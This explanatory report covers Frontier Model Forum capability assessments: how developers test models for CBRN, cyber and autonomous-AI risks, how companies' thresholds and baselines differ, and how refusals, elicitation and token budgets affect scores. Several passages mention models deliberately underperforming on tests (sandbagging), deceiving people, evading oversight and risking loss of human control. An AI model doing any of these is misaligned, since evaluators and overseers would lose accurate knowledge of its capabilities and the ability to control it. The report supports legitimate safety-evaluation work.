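# Frontier Model Forum capability assessments for CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour: methods and strength of evidence

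## The Frontier Model Forum and what its capability assessments are

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which six large American technology companies develop common practices for keeping their most advanced AI models safe. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) listed the same six members in June 2026. It is the written testimony of Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

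"Frontier" refers to the state of the art in general-purpose AI. The Forum uses a slightly broader definition for membership, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum is concerned with severe harm to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

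Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, though its policy is not to lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Several of the board members listed in the report come from policy departments, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

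According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its internal safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. These conditions do not require members to follow what the Forum publishes. Its documents describe what members do or what their experts consider good practice, and the Forum cannot enforce any of it.

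OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, which are also members of the Forum, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would be separate from the Forum and modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, and that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

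### The April 2025 report

Much of the Forum's work concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' published rules stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find one. Anthropic published an early example in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. In its introduction to a series of technical reports on the subject, the Forum counted twelve developers that had published frameworks by April 2025. Six of them (Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI) were not Forum members. The Forum saw growing agreement on the frameworks' overall structure but "significant variation" in how companies carried them out.

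The series opened on 22 April 2025 with the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which covers the testing part of a framework. The Forum uses the term "frontier capability assessment" for a procedure that examines whether a model has capabilities that could raise the risk of severe harm. These assessments usually test whether the model can help someone develop and deliver a CBRN weapon, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research and development on its own. Some developers use similar methods to test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

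The Forum calls the report a "snapshot" of current practice and a field-wide view, "not a description of any single organization's methodologies". The report therefore rarely links practices to specific companies. For example, it states that most frontier developers keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it, and that some may choose to write down their methods and scoring criteria before testing begins, but it does not name the companies in either group. Readers can learn from it what competent practice looks like, but they need other sources to find out whether a particular company follows it.

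Parts of the snapshot are already out of date. The report cites SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, as a common measure of autonomous ability. Meserole reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a version of that test, were roughly 60% at the start of 2025, and that by spring 2026 Anthropic had reported 93% for its Mythos model. When the leading models all score near the top of a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, which is known as saturation. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were approaching saturation.

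The Forum also chose not to cover in the report how to test whether safeguards work, how to establish that a model is aligned (that its aims match what its developers intend), how to monitor for harm after release, or how third parties should assess a model. The report addresses risk before mitigation, meaning what a model could do for someone if it had no safeguards. A company can therefore find a dangerous capability and still release the model with safeguards, but whether that is wise depends on evidence the report does not cover. The report also gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to call for more protection, which the Forum names as future work.

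Later documents take up some of the omitted topics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists these reports and briefs between April 2025 and the end of July 2026:

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds | Issue brief |
| 18 June 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
| 30 June 2025 | Frontier Mitigations | Technical report |
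| 30 July 2025 | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations | Issue brief |
| 4 August 2025 | Third-Party Assessments | Technical report |
| 27 January 2026 | Chain of Thought Monitorability | Issue brief |
| 30 January 2026 | Frontier AI and Nuclear Security | Research update |
| 13 February 2026 | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
| 23 February 2026 | Adversarial Distillation | Issue brief |
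| 12 May 2026 | Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks | Issue brief |
| 3 June 2026 | Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents | Issue brief |
| 7 July 2026 | Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks | Issue brief |
| 31 July 2026 | Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools: Preliminary Risks and Considerations | Issue brief |

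### Evaluations and assessments

An evaluation is one structured test of a model. An assessment usually combines several evaluations with an analysis of what the results mean for risk. This analysis requires expert judgment because a score alone does not show how dangerous a model is.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a December 2024 brief, names most of the methods. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with standard scoring, usually automated, so that testers can repeat it and compare models over time. In red teaming, people probe a model for flaws and dangerous abilities, often by playing a particular kind of attacker. Red teaming is less repeatable than a benchmark but better at finding problems nobody had thought to look for.

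A controlled trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task, rather than testing the model alone. Researchers split participants into a group that has the model and a control group that does not, then give both the same task. The difference in performance is called uplift. In the Forum's example, both groups attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen, one with a frontier model and the other with only web search. The measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group may use. A model that only repeats what any search engine would return provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming in a transcript.

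Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability, through better prompts, added tools, more computing time or further training. Without it, a test can badly understate what a model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score close to zero on a test of weapons knowledge even if it could answer most of the questions correctly.

Developers combine these methods into three common types of assessment, which the Frontier Model Forum illustrates from biology:

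- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one already assessed, for example by checking whether it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that the developer earlier judged safe enough to release.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm; if they think novices fail at biological weapons for want of laboratory skill, the test is whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols.
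- A threat simulation assessment plays out a large part of an attack with safe substitutes, for example by having novices carry out a simulated version of the core steps, with and without the model, and measuring how much more often those with the model succeed.

The Forum acknowledges that bottleneck assessments and threat simulations overlap in practice. It does not present the list as complete, and says that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid".

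### What "strength of evidence" means

Evaluations differ widely in the resources they take and the strength of the evidence they provide. Automated benchmarks are fast but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do. Expert red teaming and uplift studies need skilled people and more time, but can examine complicated scenarios in more depth. Companies choose among them based on budgets, release dates and how capable they expect the model to be.

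In that trade-off, cost is easier to understand than strength. "Strength" covers at least three different properties, and an evaluation can have one without the others. The Forum's report discusses each property, but in scattered places.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The Frontier Model Forum asks for evaluations that "accurately measure the capabilities they claim to assess", and concedes that developers often do too little to check this for benchmarks. If a model declines to answer, its low score reflects its willingness rather than its capability. A high score may reflect memory if the questions and answers were in the training data. The Forum's July 2024 brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, warns that small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in a score. It calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively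 immature" and notes that there is little scientific consensus to draw on.

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in the real world. It is the main advantage of the expensive methods, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as giving "more externally valid evidence of risk". Even the most realistic simulation differs from an actual attack, though, and the errors can go in either direction. A laboratory trial may make an attack look easier than it is, because participants are given a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal, which a real attacker would have to arrange alone. Tests can also understate the risk, because a model that fails to help in one scenario might help in a slightly different one that nobody tested.

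Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and it depends heavily on the number of observations. Suppose a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a task, from 20% to 40%. A trial with 20 people in each group would miss this effect more than two times out of three, by the usual standard of significance. Researchers would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore doesn't show that there is none, and the Forum advises caution with negative results because noise can hide a real capability.

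A test can measure performance precisely without showing what that performance means in practice. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments with viruses, many of the kind a researcher would ask about a photograph of a failed experiment. The Forum describes the test as validated by experts, which bears on its construct validity. If the questions are treated as a random sample of such problems, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points either way. A trial with human participants would need hundreds of people to match that precision. But a correct answer about a failed cell culture doesn't show whether a beginner with that answer could get the next culture to grow, and adding more questions wouldn't reduce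 that uncertainty.

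## Threat models and thresholds: deciding what to test for

Developers decide what to test by working back from a harm to a capability. They start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI could help. They then use it to set a threshold, a point at which they commit to further testing or stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies that don't set thresholds in advance are likely to make these decisions ad hoc and will find it harder to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

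### From a harm to a capability

Capability assessment begins with choosing which harms to test for. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frontier AI frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible.

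Companies have no common figure for "severe" harm. The Forum describes it as serious harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. An attack that killed a thousand people would far exceed OpenAI's threshold without coming close to Anthropic's.

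Next, analysts name the actor. They can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask who could cause it with AI, or start from what models can do and ask who might misuse it. The Forum advises combining the two approaches. The choice of actor largely determines the test. To help someone with little training make a known chemical weapon, a model has to teach well, whereas helping a team of experts design a new pathogen requires research ability, which a trial with novices would reveal little about.

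Analysts then break the path to harm into stages. In cybersecurity, they can borrow much of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), recommends using established catalogues of attackers' methods, such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, and studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. A finished scenario describes the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques at each stage and the likely damage. It should also include its assumptions, including what skills and tools the attacker already has.

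A stage of an attack matters for testing if attackers tend to fail there and a model could help them through it. For biological weapons, the stages include forming the idea for a weapon, acquiring materials, designing the weapon and releasing it. A model can explain a laboratory protocol, but it can't supply a laboratory or dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that information alone may not be enough.

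OpenAI reasons in the same way about nuclear weapons. Builders need fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It prioritises biological evaluations because it considers the potential harm greater. Anthropic's thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. An assessment labelled "CBRN" may therefore include little or no nuclear testing.

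The last step is to turn the difficult stages into a testable capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical capability levels" as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Meta's example of such a capability is "PhD level proficiency in biology".

A benchmark can leave out much of the threat scenario it is meant to represent. The Forum suggests that a company might link the feasibility of a cyber scenario to its model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a nearly saturated test of software skills. Fixing ordinary software bugs is quite different from breaking into a defended network, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could break into one.

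Threat models also go out of date as attackers find unexpected uses for AI, so the Forum advises companies to revise them whenever they learn of new incidents or test results.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum's papers describe four ways to draw the line.

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and many large models pose no special danger. The Forum considers compute useful mainly as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

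A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk thresholds are the most direct approach because they limit what society cares about. But aviation regulators can draw on long records of aircraft failures, and AI developers have no comparable data. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that decision should involve people well beyond the companies.

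A capability threshold specifies a model capability that would be unacceptably dangerous without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for the capability directly. The weakness of this kind of threshold is that the danger may depend on who has access to the model and how they use it.

Meta uses outcome-based thresholds. The company lists outcomes it will not accept and scenarios that lead to them, then tests whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible. This keeps the tests tied to real harms, but realistic scenarios are hard to write, and no company can be sure its list is complete.

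Capability thresholds became the most common choice because capabilities indicate danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk. Developers still have to estimate risk, however, and the Forum lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question.

Google's cyber threshold shows how hard it is to separate capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The Forum classes it as a capability threshold, but a model reaches it by giving enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so Google can't apply the threshold without estimating risk.

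OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. Like computing power, perplexity tracks general ability and is not directly linked to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

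### Where the companies agree

In May 2025 the Forum found that its members' biology thresholds were variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

In February 2026 it found two such questions for cyberattacks: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an entire attack without human help. A human group can run only as many attacks as its skilled people can handle, whereas an autonomous system could attack many targets at once, around the clock.

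The table shows each company's main thresholds. Microsoft and OpenAI have several tiers, and the table gives the one they call "High". For OpenAI, this means that a model could amplify existing paths to severe harm. OpenAI's wording is from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied it on 1 September. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the table follows the Forum's record of their biology thresholds in May 2025 and their cyber thresholds in January 2026.

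| Company | Date of wording | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2025; January 2026 | "Material uplift", beyond publicly available research or tools, that lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | No cyber threshold |
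| Google | April 2026 | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | May 2025; January 2026 | Small groups with low or moderate skill become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, or automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software |
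| Microsoft | May 2025; January 2026 | "Meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a novel one | "Meaningful uplift" to a person of low to medium skill in creating and conducting highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that lets novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |

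The companies agree on biology, though not exactly. Google describes attackers by their resources, while the others describe them by their skill or training. The companies also use skill labels differently. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice", whereas Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of medium skill. A biology graduate could therefore be a novice under OpenAI's definition and medium-skilled under Microsoft's.

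Companies agree less on using help to non-experts as a cyber threshold than the Forum's summary suggests. Of the thresholds in the table, only Microsoft's mentions a low-skilled attacker. Amazon's describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations. Google, Meta and OpenAI don't specify the attacker, and Meta and OpenAI focus on what the model can automate. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, though the Forum's January 2026 record included one for Anthropic that covered significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks.

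Frameworks cover skilled attackers less than beginners. Several biology frameworks have thresholds for experts who develop a novel weapon, but the Forum found full agreement only on the need to measure how much models help low-skilled people. The Forum notes that cyber frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though they may be able to do the most harm. A company could follow the shared cyber thresholds without ever measuring how much its model helps such a group.

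### How the wording changes the answer

Most of the companies' thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that these words have no agreed meaning. Companies have to judge for themselves how much help is too much, which makes their results hard to compare.

Developers also use different baselines to measure how much their models help. In May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon used publicly available research and tools.

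An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a company asks people with basic training in biology to complete a harmless stand-in for a difficult laboratory procedure. With the new model, 36% succeed. Without it, 10% succeed using the tools of 2021, 14% using the online resources of 2023, and 32% using everything publicly available on the day of the trial, including other companies' models.

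Suppose also that all three companies consider a gain of 20 percentage points significant. The gain is 26 points over OpenAI's baseline and 22 over Anthropic's, so the model crosses both companies' thresholds. It is only 4 points over Amazon's baseline, so the model does not cross Amazon's threshold. If the companies required a gain of 25 points instead, the model would cross only OpenAI's threshold. Amazon also asks whether a non-expert could produce a weapon "reliably", and a 36% success rate might fail that condition whichever baseline is used.

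Both sides of the dispute over baselines have good arguments. With a moving baseline, each new model might add 4 percentage points to what was already available and none would cross the threshold, even as novices' success rate climbed from 10% to 36% and beyond. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A careless company could also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes less informative with time. In the example, a model that helped 32% of participants succeed would cross OpenAI's threshold even though they could already get as much help elsewhere. Holding the model back would put its developer at a disadvantage without making an attack harder.

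A fixed baseline measures how much more dangerous the world has become since a given year, while a moving baseline measures how much danger a particular release would add. A trial with two control groups could measure both, but it would cost more, and a true 2021 control group is hard to arrange now that search engines return AI-written answers.

Companies have changed their baselines since May 2025, in different directions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still uses 2021 as its baseline for biology and chemistry. Google now compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline, while a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

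A company can use a fixed baseline for capability and still consider its rivals later. In June 2025 the Forum reported that OpenAI's framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival.

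Cyber thresholds also use vague terms. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the Forum found limited agreement on what good security practice is. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was then developing, was at this level. Despite the vague terms, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first model to reach it.

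### Why thresholds for autonomous behaviour are less settled

In June 2025 the Forum described the risks of autonomous behaviour as "entirely novel", with no established way to assess them. Analysts of biological and cyber threats can study past attacks, but autonomous behaviour had no such history. The category also combines two different dangers. An AI system might pursue aims that conflict with what people intend, or it might speed up AI research so much that governments and companies can't keep up. The Forum found that each member's framework included at least two of the three domains (CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour), so some members may have left out autonomous behaviour.

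The usual threat model also fits poorly, because it assumes a human attacker who does better with the AI model than without it. When an AI system acts against people's wishes, there may be no human attacker. When AI speeds up AI research, the person it helps is a legitimate researcher at the company, and the harm would come later, through more powerful systems. Google treats the ability to speed up research as a factor that could make several other risks worse.

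Companies have chosen very different thresholds for AI's contribution to AI research. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Google has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

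Anthropic's threshold has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. An AI workforce that cost three times as much as the people it replaced could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's threshold for automation.

The second condition is that AI has plausibly caused the pace of AI progress to double. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would not count a steady pace of progress as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. OpenAI's biology threshold, by contrast, depends on what people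 could have done without the model.

Anthropic has revised this part of its policy repeatedly. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. It split the research threshold in two in March 2025. It clarified a later version in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) had already reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

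Thresholds for AI systems that might act against their developers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) among the areas where the company was still developing threat models. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control, but the company considers them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. Google tracks whether a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

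Anthropic's threshold in this area depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it once Anthropic uses it to help train its successor, so a capability test alone can't establish whether the model has crossed it.

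## Drawing out what a model can do before measuring it

Thresholds concern what a model can do, but a test records only what it did on one occasion with one set-up. A model may score low because it lacks the ability, or because it refused to answer, lacked a tool, ran out of computing time or underperformed on purpose. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone which one applies.

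High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can, unless it memorised the answer. Elicitation therefore matters most when a company wants to rule out a dangerous capability, but it affects every type of assessment. A comparison between two models is unfair if testers worked harder on one of them. Testers may wrongly conclude that a model can't help someone past a bottleneck because their prompts were poor. The result of a trial with human participants depends on how well they use the model.

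The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes its capability results as a lower bound because further elicitation could bring out more capability.

### Choosing the version to test

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test the model they will release, or one very similar. This is awkward because a model can keep changing until shortly before release. Some developers are exploring whether they can test a snapshot from late in training, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within set bounds. In April 2025 the Forum considered these techniques unreliable, so developers had to make conservative guesses about how much a model might still improve.

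Outside testers may also evaluate a version that differs from the released model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger version is safer than testing a weaker one, because if the stronger version lacks a capability, the released model probably does too. If a weaker version lacked it, the released model might still have it.

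The release version also refuses many dangerous questions. The Forum recommends that developers assess separate versions that refuse less, sometimes with extra training in the capability of concern. It reasons that motivated attackers can often reach the abilities that refusals hide. OpenAI calls such versions "helpful-only".

Testers who have only a model's release version must decide how to count refusals, and the choice can change the conclusion. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct, which is equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. The model would have reached the threshold by answering 10 of those 16 questions correctly, but nobody can tell from the score whether it could have.

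OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. On the 60-question test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. It assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if a model refuses the most specialised ones. OpenAI's method is flawed too, because a model's adjusted score rises when its developer trains it to refuse more. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to this effect.

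Low-refusal versions avoid the counting problem, but they aren't always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the released Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the released version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI counts the better result. The small gaps suggest that refusals didn't cause the low scores.

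Few outsiders get such versions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5, testers using its API received refusals to flagged questions. They could score a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Neither option measured what Fable 5 could do in the restricted areas, and Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public. SecureBio had better access to Astra, including a helpful-only version before release.

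### Matching the attacker's effort

Testers could spend unlimited time on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, so the Forum advises matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. A well-funded group might be able to retrain a model, while a lone beginner would depend on tools that are easy to find. The Forum also suggests that assessment teams work closely with the colleagues who carry out the last stages of training, who know how to get the best from the model. When a model is only a small improvement over an earlier one, developers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using past assessments, but a big jump in capability calls for new experiments.

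Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer's effort matches the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on this criterion. The developer promised further training, optimised prompts, useful tools and several copies of the model working together. It also promised resources in line with those of the attackers in its threat models, but didn't specify what those resources were or how much computing power it would use for further training.

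A test that allows a model few tokens (words or fragments of words) could understate what even a poor and inexperienced attacker could get from it. In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, a security company. The study let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. In separate experiments with simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

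Testers spend more than a single attacker would because they need to attempt many tasks several times each. At $10 an attempt, 70 tasks with five attempts each would cost $3,500 per model, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is an economical budget, but it isn't the limit of the model's ability. An attacker who needs only one success might pay more.

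### Tools and computing time

A model with internet access and other tools will perform differently from the same model without them. Testers can also miss what several models could do together, for example if one is good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out. The Forum lists both as weaknesses of bottleneck assessments.

The best measurements concern computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models large token budgets, let them replace earlier work with summaries to keep going, and allowed repeated answers. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity when the budget rose from its usual level.

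| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
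| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to little more than one extra problem solved. The gains on the software benchmarks were small because their usual budgets were already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, where the comparison starts from 1 million tokens, scores on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25%.

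On HealthBench, by contrast, a token budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and least where feedback is weak or absent. If so, token budgets should matter more for cyber tests, where an exploit either works or fails, than for biology questions that only laboratory experiments could settle. This is an extrapolation, since none of the seven benchmarks covers biological weapons.

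Feedback during testing also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge usually has no answer key, so the larger gain would overstate how much a model could help them. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was correct, even if the model later changed its answer.

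AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. At about five points per doubling, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens would reach nearly 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

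A small token budget limits performance most on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Time horizons in cyber evaluations therefore depend strongly on the budget. At the current frontier, they rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed budget can understate progress between generations.

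AISI and McFadyen et al. both recommend reporting performance as a curve over a range of budgets. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. Readers can't tell from a single score with no stated budget whether the model had reached its limit.

### Fixable failures and expiry dates

After a poor result, testers have to work out what went wrong. The Forum distinguishes between easily fixed problems (such as a bad prompt or a broken tool), limitations that certain attackers might overcome in certain settings, and fundamental gaps in ability. Erratic scores on similar tasks, or a score far below what the model's other results would predict, suggest that the test may be at fault.

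Simple faults occur even in published results. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after releasing the model because it had misconfigured the test. It also replaced the automated grader for a cyber benchmark after finding that the grader's errors limited how high a model could score.

Knowing where a model failed can also change how we interpret the result. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, failed to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

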